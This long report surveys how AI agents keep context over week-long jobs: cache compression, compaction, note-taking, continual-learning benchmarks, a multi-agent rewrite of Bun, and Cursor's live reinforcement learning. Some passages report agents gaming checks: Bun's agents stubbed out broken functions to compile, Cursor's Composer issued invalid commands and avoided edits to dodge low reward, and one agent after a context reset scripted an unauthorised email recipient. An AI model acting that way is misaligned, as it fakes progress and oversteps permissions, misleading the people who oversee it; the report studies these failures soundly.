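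Open models released in 2025 reduce this in several ways. DeepSeek-R1 compresses each layer's keys and values into 576 numbers per token, compared with 2,048 in the example above. In Google's Gemma 3, five out of six layers attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces the cache in three out of four layers with a fixed-size memory and compresses the rest much as DeepSeek does. The table applies each design to the same 80-layer model.

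| Design | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|
| 64 heads, each with its own keys and values | 2,621 GB |
| 64 heads sharing 8 sets of keys and values (the example above) | 328 GB |
| Compressed keys and values, as in DeepSeek-R1 | 92 GB |
| Full cache in one layer out of six, as in Gemma 3 | 55 GB |
| Compressed cache in one layer out of four, as in Kimi Linear | 23 GB |

With the last design, the cache for Nesov's 15 million tokens would take up about 346 GB, roughly as much as one million tokens in the original example. Without compression, it would take up 4.9 TB. Nesov pointed out that a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips has about 14 TB of fast memory, roughly three times as much, and he expected systems with 147 TB around 2028.

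Amodei seems broadly right that memory is an engineering problem. Layers with a fixed-size memory save space but can't look up an exact detail from long ago, so designers keep some layers with a full cache.

### Finding a fact and acting on it

The best-known test of long context hides one sentence, the "needle", in a very long text and asks the model about it. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro already had near-perfect recall on this test at up to a million tokens in February 2024. But the model knows from the question what to look for, while an agent halfway through a job usually has to realise for itself that something from days earlier applies.

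Researchers at Meta have described how agents can fail to use information that is still in their context window. The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* reports that agents notice a constraint early on and then violate it while fixing an unrelated bug. They also repeat a command that has just failed, with hardly any change, or treat an error they have already diagnosed as new. The researchers say that a longer history doesn't solve the problem.

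*Experience Rot* (2026) measured a related failure in six models. Agents did one or more tasks of the same kind, then a final one. In some runs, the tool had changed by the final task to require a different field or value, so the earlier experience was out of date. With valid experience in the conversation, agents succeeded on 97–100% of final tasks, however many earlier tasks they had done. With out-of-date experience, they succeeded on 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten.

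These agents could evidently find and use the information in their context, since they did so almost perfectly when it was correct. But they stuck to an old way of doing something more firmly the more often they had seen it. Information often goes out of date during a week on a real job, as prices change, colleagues rename files, and users change their minds.

Amodei's explanation is that companies train models on shorter contexts than they serve. That could well explain why models miss needles, but it fits these results less well, because success with valid experience did not fall as the conversation grew. However, the experiment varied the number of earlier tasks and wasn't designed to test his claim. Training could still solve the problem, but developers would have to train models on long records in which some facts stop being true. Training on longer records alone might not help much.

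Agents also get less careful as a job goes on. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test in which they analyse data over many turns with a user, they took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per turn in the late stages than in the early ones. They explored at the start but later relied on what they had already built and checked less, so an early mistake in the data could affect everything after it.

The same researchers tried resetting the agent's environment once, partway through. The reset helped on tasks where accuracy had been low without it and hurt where accuracy had been high, which makes sense if a reset removes bad work along with good. Some of that pattern may be chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by their accuracy on the same turns they were comparing. If a task is picked for an unusually bad run, accuracy will tend to be higher on any second attempt.

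### What compaction loses

In the usual form of compaction, the harness has a model summarize the record, deletes the record, and starts a new context with the original instructions and the summary. When the window fills again, the next summary covers only the previous summary and the new work, so anything the first summary left out is lost unless it was saved in a file.

These losses multiply. If each round preserved 80% of the details the agent still needed, four rounds would preserve about 41% (0.8⁴). Simen Svale of the software company Sanity writes in *How we solved the agent memory problem* that, in his experience, an agent retained the outline of events but not the specifics after three or four rounds. It might know that the team had discussed how users log in but be unable to continue the work. It could search for the missing details, but it no longer knew what to search for.

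Sanity instead finds stretches of related work and reduces each one to a sentence or two of narrative and a list of facts, such as which script supplies a setting. Svale reports that this works much better, but he is describing his own company's system and relies on experience rather than a controlled comparison.

*Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) takes a similar approach and tests its parts. Its system, CarryOn, condenses old steps into reusable pieces of task state instead of writing a complete new summary each time. In one case the agent submitted a form it had filled in earlier, and in another it reused exchange rates it had saved, without repeating the work. The researchers also hid parts of this state from the agent on 40 tasks from OSWorld 2.0. When they left only the record of completed progress, the agent no longer had the goals, constraints and unmet requirements it needed to finish.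 A good summary therefore has to include what remains to be done and what the agent must not do, which are both easy to leave out of an account of what happened.

A lost constraint can be dangerous. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an internal OpenAI report from October 2026 about an agent whose context was reset mid-task. The agent then moved on to an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing message, but never ran them. Zava recommends that the harness reload the task and the agent's permissions after every reset or compaction, before the agent can use tools again.

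### What notes keep, and when agents find them

External memory avoids repeated summarising, but the agent has to find most of what it saved. The harness loads a coding agent's instruction files at the start, but saved results, patches and copies of files stay in ordinary folders until the agent looks for them. *Memorix* (2026) studied 19 work histories linked to 48 later tasks and found that agents sometimes needed extra rounds of searching to reach the relevant history, and on some tasks never reached it.

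For jobs with long pauses, Google's developers recommend storing the state of the task explicitly. In *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, Saboo and Dong (2026) build an agent that onboards a new employee over two weeks. It sends documents, waits days for signatures, arranges accounts, and waits again for a laptop. They say that an agent that sleeps for three days and then reloads its whole conversation often hallucinates approvals that nobody gave. Their agent instead keeps a durable record of its current step and sleeps until an event, such as a signature, wakes it. This design also saves money because the model doesn't reread two weeks of messages at every step. The article is a tutorial for Google's own tools and contains no measurements.

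To decide when an agent should consult its notes, Meta's researchers pair it with a second agent that reviews the latest steps at fixed intervals and updates a store of facts, requirements, failed commands and successful fixes. The second agent then either adds a short reminder to the working agent's next step or adds nothing. The working agent repeats mistakes if it gets too few reminders and is distracted if it gets too many. The Decoder reports that selective reminders improved scores on two benchmarks.

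*Experience Rot* compared four ways for an agent to keep experience from an earlier task. The researchers left the earlier task in the conversation, had the agent write notes in a memory file for a new session, retrieved the three most relevant entries from that file, or gave the agent a reusable script along with the notes. Without the experience, agents succeeded on only 3–10% of the final tasks. When the experience was out of date, success fell by 53 percentage points if it was in the conversation, but by only 20 to 30 points with the other three methods.

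The notes were not much more accurate. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files contained the old field or value, as did 92% of the notes that came with a script. But agents with a note checked the documentation in 24–34% of cases, compared with 2% for agents with the conversation. Agents that worked from a note seem to have been more willing to check whether it still held.

A smaller context may also help by itself. According to Anthropic figures that Voss cites, clearing stale context improved an agent's performance by 29%, and adding a memory tool raised the gain to 39%. If these figures are correct, clearing context produced most of the gain, but Voss's editor notes that they still need to be verified.

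### Agents that carry on without a reset

Most tests of agents hide these problems because they start every task with a clean environment. Romain Froger, a doctoral student at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and his co-authors removed this reset in *No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences*, a 2026 paper under review for the machine learning conference ICLR 2027. According to Voss, they turned two existing benchmarks into sequences in which the conversation, memory, files and earlier actions carry over from one task to the next.

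One is GAIA2, which Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) introduced in *GAIA2* to bring tests closer to a world that changes while the agent works. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on one of Meta's small models, describes it as 800 tasks in simulated everyday applications such as email, calendars and shopping. The other is SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks. Voss reports that agents with good scores on separate tasks got noticeably less reliable once context, files and earlier errors built up, but gives no scores from the paper, so it's hard to say how large the effect is.

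Keeping everything can sometimes help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five agents on sequences of research tasks, with and without resets. All five reached good solutions sooner on average when their earlier work carried over, but their final results did not consistently improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained a lot and nearly caught up with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed best with resets. Perhaps stronger models can rediscover what they need, so they lose less when the harness clears their memory. Whether agents learn general lessons from such sequences is a separate question.

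If agents manage their memory badly because nobody has trained them to do it, developers can train them. Froger and his co-authors propose sequential reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an agent on one task at a time, so it doesn't reward the agent for leaving its files in good order for the next task. In the sequential version, the agent works through a long series of tasks, and its earlier actions affect how well it can do later ones. Voss reports that this made agents more reliable, including on kinds of task they hadn't trained on.

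*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trains agents to use ordinary files as memory. In one environment, an agent shops for the same customer over six sessions. The harness erases the conversation after each session, so the agent keeps only what it has saved in files. The other environments cover research questions, machine learning experiments and software repair, with 11,218 repair tasks from 93 code repositories. A program or a judge can score the results in every environment.

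Its follow-up, *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), gives an example from the shopping sessions. The customer first buys a phone case in black rather than space grey. Three purchases later she wants a curtain in a colour that fits her earlier choices, and the agent must pick between black and light grey. It can succeed only if it wrote down the colour of the phone case, though nobody had told it that colour would matter. The follow-up uses on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects the model's own attempts token by token. This gives much more information per attempt than a single score at the end.

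This seems the most promising route to holding the context of a week-long task, because agents can practise choosing what to remember thousands of times. But the customer's colour is very easy to remember. In a real job, a missing note may go unnoticed for weeks, and the agent then has to work out which of many possible notes it should have written.

### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

In May 2026 a group of agents completed a much larger project than any of these tests. Jarred Sumner had created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, in a programming language called Zig. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude did this in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable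 5, so he is not a neutral source. But the code is public, and Willison (2026) found signs in his own copy of Claude Code that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version of Bun.

The original program had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is over five million tokens, so no agent could have fit even the original program in a million-token window. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once, each on a small part. Most of what an agent needed to know about the rest was outside its context window.

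Much of what the agents needed to know was in the old code. Sumner chose a mechanical, file-by-file translation, so each agent could read the Zig version to see exactly what its Rust file had to do. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express typical Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide called PORTING.md. Agents also went through the data structures to work out how long the program needs each piece of memory, and recorded the results in a table, LIFETIMES.tsv. Other agents reviewed both files, and Sumner read them too. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

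The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and nothing worked when it was done. From then on, compiler errors and failing tests served as the list of remaining work. The compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which the workflow saved to files and divided among the agents. It then did the same with failing tests. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they work whichever language Bun itself uses, and one full run makes over a million checks. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. An agent that joined late could work from an error message, the old file, the new file and the guide, without knowing the project's history.

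The procedure was in about 50 workflows, loops that hand out work, have it reviewed and apply the corrections. When something went wrong, Sumner had Claude change the loop. Early on, several agents ran commands that disturbed one another's unsaved work, so the instructions soon forbade them. Later, agents got code to compile by replacing broken functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

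He also deliberately gave each reviewer only the changed code, without the reasoning behind it, and told it to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught a case where the program handed a piece of memory to another library to close later, but Rust would free it immediately. An agent that had just persuaded itself the code was correct might have missed this, so a full memory of the week would be a disadvantage for some jobs.

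Sumner supplied the rest of the memory himself, including the sense of the whole project that Cotra doubts a task list can capture. He decided to translate everything at once and keep the old structure, and he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and adjusting the workflows. This was still much less work than writing the code, which he estimates would have taken three engineers about a year.

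This arrangement takes a lot of reading. Before the merge, the agents wrote 690 million tokens, about what 15 agents would produce writing nonstop at 50 tokens a second for 11 days. They read about 78 billion, or 113 for every token they wrote. About 92% of that input came from caches, which cost much less than processing the text again. The total would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

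Agents can already work coherently for longer than a week on a project like this one, and the size of the context window was not the limiting factor. But Bun was close to an ideal case. The old code served as a complete specification, tests showed within minutes whether a change was right, and the engineer knew the program better than anyone. A bookkeeping firm could write its own version of PORTING.md, and its agents could check every total against the bank statements, but no test would catch an agent forgetting why a client wanted an invoice left alone.

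## Whether agents learn from feedback while their weights stay fixed

Notes can carry lessons from one job to the next, as well as within a job. In experiments in 2026, an agent with fixed weights got better at a recurring job when somebody told it the right answer and it wrote the answer down. It improved much less when it was told only that it had failed, and the lessons often didn't help with other jobs.

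### How the loop works

After an agent does a job and gets feedback, it turns the feedback into a written lesson, which the harness saves in external memory. On a later job, the agent searches the memory, finds the lesson and acts on it. To test whether the memory helps, researchers run the same agent on the same jobs without it and compare the results.

*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) writes the update as

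Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

where S is the text the agent keeps, D is the latest batch of experience and U is the procedure that revises the text. The model isn't in the formula because it never changes. Researchers then measure *plasticity*, which is how much an update improves the agent on the current task, and *stability*, which is how its performance on earlier tasks changes. The third of the four steps, improving from deployment feedback, needs both.

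*CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, described an agent that improved over repeated attempts at simulated science tasks, such as growing a plant, with no change to its weights. The memory the agent saved also raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks.

Agents can also fail when they save or apply a lesson, not only when they retrieve it. A bookkeeping agent might save the invoice rule in too broad a form, or find it and apply it to the wrong client. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) found that agents that reused their saved material tended to improve, but reuse didn't guarantee success.

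### Ninety-seven banking tasks, four times each

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, July 2026) is the most direct test of learning from deployment feedback. The agent works for a bank and talks to a customer simulated by another model. It has to find the bank's rules among roughly 700 policy documents and then make the right changes to a database. A program checks the final database against the correct one. The best published models succeed about 25% of the time, and only about 40% even with the relevant documents in the prompt.

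Tablan and colleagues ran each of the 97 tasks four times under up to three conditions.

- **No memory.** The agent can search the policy documents but keeps nothing between attempts.
- **Experience.** After each attempt the agent learns only whether it succeeded. If it did, it saves the decisive action as a "verified rule". If it failed, it may save only a warning about what to avoid, because it doesn't know the right answer.
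- **Instruction.** After a failure the agent also receives the correct sequence of actions, along with a comparison with what it did.

Each rule has the form "when the customer does this, then do that". If a rule is based on a correction, the harness rejects the rule if it leaves out an essential detail, such as a product name or an amount.

| Model and condition | Successful attempts | Tasks solved, first attempt | Tasks solved, fourth attempt |
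|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 6 | 7 |
| Mistral Large, experience | 10.3% | 5 | 14 |
| Mistral Large, instruction | 17.0% | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 22 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, instruction | 39.7% | 26 | 48 |

The conditions started at about the same level, and only the notes carried over between attempts, so the notes almost certainly caused the rise. Corrections helped much more than verdicts. Of the 84 tasks Mistral never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and five with verdicts.

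But the agents still failed often, even though they received the correct actions after every failure. Mistral never solved 65 of the 97 tasks, and Sonnet never solved 35. To use a stored answer, an agent has to recognise the situation from what the customer says, find the right rule and carry out every step.

Mistral also failed to repeat some of its successes. After solving a task under instruction, it solved the same task on the next attempt 65% of the time, little better than the 61% it managed with no memory. Under experience the figure was 88%, perhaps because the agent could already reliably carry out solutions it had found for itself.

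Tablan and colleagues argue that the agents did more than look up stored answers, because the customer behaves differently in each conversation and each model did better when it read the other's notes. Sonnet's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with notes that the much weaker Mistral had written. Mistral reached 28.9% with Sonnet's notes, higher than the roughly 24% it reached even on its fourth attempt with its own notes. So a firm could probably keep some of its agents' experience when it changes models.

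The lessons barely helped with other tasks, though. The agents attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so the memory already held dozens of lessons when they reached the later tasks. Their first attempts were still no better than those of an agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. That is plausible, but it means the experiment shows agents learning to handle particular situations that recur, rather than improving at banking tasks in general.

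The feedback was also never wrong, which is unrealistic. Suppose one verdict in ten were mistaken, in either direction. Without memory, Mistral succeeds 6.4% of the time, so 1,000 attempts would produce 64 successes and 936 failures. About 58 of the successes and 94 of the failures would be marked as successes, so about 62% of Mistral's first "verified rules" would record something that hadn't worked. For Sonnet, which succeeds more often, the share would be about 25%. Such errors would be hard to undo because the design doesn't allow later notes to contradict a verified rule. Tablan and colleagues leave noisy feedback to other parts of Spark, their memory system, and did not test those parts here.

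All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, though they released their data and code. They ran each condition only once and didn't test Sonnet with verdicts alone. It would be useful for somebody else to repeat the experiment with some wrong verdicts mixed in.

### Ordering tasks so that early ones help

An agent can't show that it has learned anything if its tasks are unrelated. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "compositional" sequences, in which later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and compares them with "naive" sequences, which don't guarantee this overlap. The tasks cover coding, research and reasoning about language.

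Good memory designs were hard to tell from bad ones on the naive sequences, while the compositional sequences showed more clearly which designs helped agents learn. On naive sequences and separate test tasks, memory often helped agents little and sometimes made them worse. An agent's apparent ability to learn therefore depends heavily on how much its jobs have in common. Bookkeeping should be fairly favourable to learning, since the same clients and forms recur every month.

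*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) takes a similar approach with five sequences of 100 tasks, ordered by difficulty and by how much each skill might help later. After each task, the agent gets feedback and can revise its written skills. Researchers compare this agent's results with those of an agent that does every task separately.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) goes further in hiding what there is to learn. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and some prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database's structure changes, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true. Other tasks include forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable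 habits. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and learnable.

A strong model might score well without learning, so the benchmark measures gain:

gain = (reward with history − reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − reward without)

On the database task, for example, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with its history and 0.205 without it. The maximum score is 1, so it gained 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, or about 44%. The table gives averages over all six tasks for eight of the 12 systems.

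| How the agent keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Whole history in the context window | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
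| Notepad the agent writes itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE, a playbook revised after each item | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad the agent writes itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. That seems right for the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 does as well as the full history when both use the same model. The comparison also favours the full history because the test sequences have at most 120 items, whereas a year of bookkeeping would not fit in any current context window.

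In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed the same 12 systems, with a best gain of about 24%. It had no results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. It also had no human score, though Snorkel AI was working on one for some tasks. Without one, it is hard to say how far that gain is from what a competent new employee would achieve.

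### Beliefs that agents keep or drop at the wrong time

The most common failures in Continual Learning Bench involve agents misjudging when to revise a belief. On the database task, agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it, despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

In the sales task, one agent made the opposite mistake. It decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. Its overall score then slipped from 0.945 to 0.936. In the next round, the agent forecast that sales would climb from 321 to 580 within four years. The score covered 75 forecasts and didn't show why any of them was off, so the agent inferred too much from a very small change.

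In another case, the agent ignored useful information while estimating patients' survival across 20 medical studies, each of which recorded different variables. At the fifteenth study, it gave the same estimate for 28 of the 36 patient groups because that study's data didn't include the variables that defined those groups. Earlier studies had covered some of those variables, and the point of the task was to reuse that evidence. No system learned much on this task.

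Keeping notes can make an agent perform worse than starting fresh each time. In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 in total when it started fresh, but only about 115 when it kept a notepad. It did slightly better with its full history than when it started fresh, so the problem was probably what it wrote down or how it used the notes.

Asawa and colleagues also split each gain into the part from the first item after conditions change, when the agent can rely only on older knowledge, and the part from later items. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on those first items. It adapted quickly to each new version of a task but carried little over to the next. Sonnet with a notepad retained the most but was slower to take in new information.

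Other experiments found the same conflict between learning and retaining. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tested three methods that let agents revise their own instructions. One of them, GEPA, rewrites a single prompt that the agent uses for every kind of task. GEPA raised scores on the tasks the agent was practising by an average of 6.2 points, the largest gain of the three, but lowered scores on other tasks by 4.3 points. An agent with fixed weights can therefore still forget, because a new instruction can displace or contradict an old one.

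Sorting lessons by type of work helps. In a test on repairing code, *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) compared an agent that used all its lessons on every task with one that retrieved only lessons from the same family of tasks. The first averaged 0.713 and the second 0.816. In a larger set of runs, the second agent scored 0.063 higher than the first and 0.055 higher than an agent that never learned, so sharing all lessons was slightly worse than learning nothing. Wang's *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) similarly found that successive improvements added up only when the procedure checked each change for damage to earlier work.

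### What the products remember

By late 2026, developers were selling much of this loop as a product. Anthropic released memory for agents on its platform in public beta in April. In its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a customer that verifies documents reports that verification sped up by 30% because its agents remember common problems from earlier sessions.

Agents that add notes session by session end up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled review meant to clean these up and find patterns, such as recurring mistakes, that no single agent can see. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Dreams*, the review reads the saved notes and the records of past sessions, then writes a new set of notes. It leaves the original set unchanged, so a developer can discard the new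 one. The feature was still a research preview in October, according to *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a user's published notes.

Keeping the original version of an agent's memory is sensible because revisions can go wrong. jc-aiwiki, an online wiki, describes one revision that shrank an agent's memory from 18,000 tokens to 122 and cut its accuracy from 66.7% to 57.1%.

Microsoft's agent service tries to save methods as well as facts. According to Shivam in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, the service looks through past work for successful patterns, wasted effort and missing steps. It then writes procedures that specify when to use an approach and what to check. Microsoft reported an improvement of about 5% on two benchmarks. Google's Dream-RSI, a more ambitious research system, uses records of past attempts as a simulator, so an agent can test a new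 search strategy against old results without redoing the work. Presumably this works only where earlier attempts explored the relevant options.

These products mix the two abilities that Nesov separates, remembering earlier work and getting better at it. An agent can follow a stated preference after retrieving a single sentence. To show that the agent has become more skilled, a developer has to test it with and without the memory on cases nobody has described to it, such as a new supplier that has billed twice. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* proposes separate stores for personal and system memory, with a small component that selects which one to consult.

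The evidence that agents learn preferences is much more credible than the evidence that they gain skill. Microsoft's 5% figure suggests some gain in skill, but the gain is small and was reported by Microsoft, which sells the product. The 30% figure comes from one customer and concerns speed, so it doesn't establish that the agents became more accurate.

### Which feedback fits in a note

A correction that states the right action, such as "Never move this client's invoices to the next quarter," is the easiest kind to save because it is already a rule. The banking experiment suggests that agents benefit from such rules even if they apply them unreliably.

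An agent told only whether its work was right or wrong has to work out why. If there are ten plausible ways to record a payment and the agent learns only that one was wrong, its chance of guessing right next time rises from one in ten to one in nine. This kind of feedback is more useful when the agent sometimes succeeds, because it can then save what worked. A single score for a large piece of work is even harder to use, as the bed-frame forecasts show.

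When a client rewrites a paragraph of a report, the agent can see what she wanted but not why. It can save the old and new versions as an example instead of stating a rule. Patel found that one rewritten passage was enough to improve a model's suggestions for the rest of a session. The usefulness of such examples may partly explain why Sonnet 4.6 learned more from its full history than from its notepad, since writing a note means deciding what matters before knowing what will come up.

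An agent that gets no feedback has nothing definite to write down, and late results help little more. If a tax authority objects to an agent's work 18 months later, the agent can't easily tell which of its choices was responsible. The banking experiment avoided this problem by giving the agent perfect feedback after every conversation.

Skill that depends on weighing many small cues is the hardest to put into notes, and Patel used the example of a saxophone student to illustrate this kind of skill. None of these tests measures anything like an editor's taste. The survival task comes closest, because the agent has to combine scattered evidence instead of applying one rule, and the systems learned least on it.

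Mowshowitz predicted it would be clear within the year that notes and long contexts were more than good enough. That prediction looks premature. They work for explicit rules in recurring situations, which probably covers much office work, but the measured gains are modest even where every result can be checked. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 11 recent model variants with frozen weights and memory that carried over between tasks, and still called continual learning a key challenge for current harnesses.

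More capable models might benefit more from the same notes, but the evidence is mixed. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it claimed that memory helped the model three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8, according to monkfrom.earth's *Claude Fable 5*. The test was apparently a single video game, *Slay the Spire*. In Continual Learning Bench, the more capable Opus 4.7 gained less from its history than Sonnet 4.6 did, so greater general ability doesn't reliably make a model better at learning from experience.

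## Whether weights can be updated from use without losing old skills

Skills such as an editor's taste are hard to put into notes, so an agent probably needs updated weights to learn them from use. Cursor already updates a released model this way every few hours. In experiments on small models, updates from use raised scores a lot and caused little measured forgetting, but the tests covered only a few of the skills a model might lose.

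### From a user's reaction to a change in the weights

The simplest signal is whether the user accepts the work. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how to turn that keypress into a reward. Suppose Cursor wants the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

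0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The reward that Cursor really uses is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The training procedure then changes the weights a little after each batch of suggestions. For one suggestion, the update is

new weights = old weights + η × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the programmer's code, a is the suggestion, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion given that code. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of weight change that raises this probability fastest. R is the reward, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The update therefore makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely.

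A correction contains more information than a reward, which is a single number and doesn't show what was wrong. If a client rewrites a paragraph of a report, a developer can train the model to predict the new paragraph word by word, as in pretraining. But the model would not have written that paragraph itself, so the training also changes many of its word choices that had nothing to do with the client's complaint.

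*Self-distillation* avoids much of this by using what the model can already do in its context window. The developer runs two copies of the model on the same job. One copy, the teacher, has the feedback in its context, and the other, the student, does not. The student writes an answer, and at each token the training procedure compares the two copies' probabilities for what should come next. It then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If this works, the student will eventually behave as if it had read the feedback. The quantity to reduce is

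loss = average over the answer's tokens of Σ S(v) × log[S(v) ÷ T(v)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, and S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give it. The loss is zero when the two agree.

In the bookkeeping example, the next word might determine whether an invoice stays in "this" quarter or moves to the "next" one. If the student gives each word a 50% probability and a teacher that has read the client's rule gives them 95% and 5%, the loss at that word is 0.83. The loss falls to 0.02 once the student reaches 90% and 10%. At most other words the rule makes no difference, so the copies already agree and training changes little.

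This also helps with long jobs, where one mistake barely affects the final score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that tries to use a nonexistent tool, gets an error, and carries on through hundreds of successful steps. Cursor inserts a hint listing the available tools just before the mistake. For that step only, it then trains the model without the hint to match the probabilities the model gives with it. Cursor used this method before releasing the model, with hints it constructed itself. A user's complaint about a particular step could presumably serve as the hint instead.

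### Cursor's updates every few hours

The formula for updating the weights from rewards is only correct for suggestions that the current model made. Each time the weights change, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect new data from it. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours per step. Data was plentiful because Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

According to Jain, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the 28% is a relative increase, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from the model learning when not to make a suggestion. Users had at least a fifth fewer bad suggestions to dismiss, which is useful but a much smaller advance than learning to write better code.

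Cursor later extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs its test suites on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the agent responded 10.3% faster.

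These gains are small, but a company that can repeat them several times a day may not need large ones. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long the gains keep adding up. Their test suites should catch a serious loss of coding ability, but a coding company has little reason to check whether its agent has become worse at unrelated tasks, such as writing letters.

Composer also learned to game its reward. At first, Cursor threw out any example with an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer then learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward. A bookkeeping agent that lost points for every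 rejected entry might learn to query every invoice.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is a bigger risk in live training but easier to catch, because real users complain when they don't get what they want. That is probably true of an agent that stops editing, but less convincing for faults users don't notice, such as a security hole in code they keep. In both of Cursor's examples, staff also had to find the problem and rewrite the reward. Live training therefore needs continual human attention, even though nobody labels the training examples by hand.

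All this improves one shared model. When a programmer rejects an edit, the next version may become slightly better for everyone, but it doesn't learn that this programmer dislikes long functions. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations or types of work, but one person's reactions would be far too few for the present method. If half of all edits stayed in the code and an update raised that share by 2.28%, to 51.1%, Cursor would need to observe about 30,000 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A programmer who received 50 edits a day would take more than three years to supply both sets.

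### When a deployed system should keep learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that Cursor's practice should be much more common. Their claim covers "measurable deployment", where a system still receives a trustworthy signal about its performance after release and its surroundings are too complex for it to have learned the best behaviour beforehand. Unlike a program that has solved checkers, a recommendation system still has more to learn because its recommendations change its users' tastes. The outside world, the owner's goals and the situations it encounters change too. Like Sutton and Javed, they argue that a fixed system therefore falls behind.

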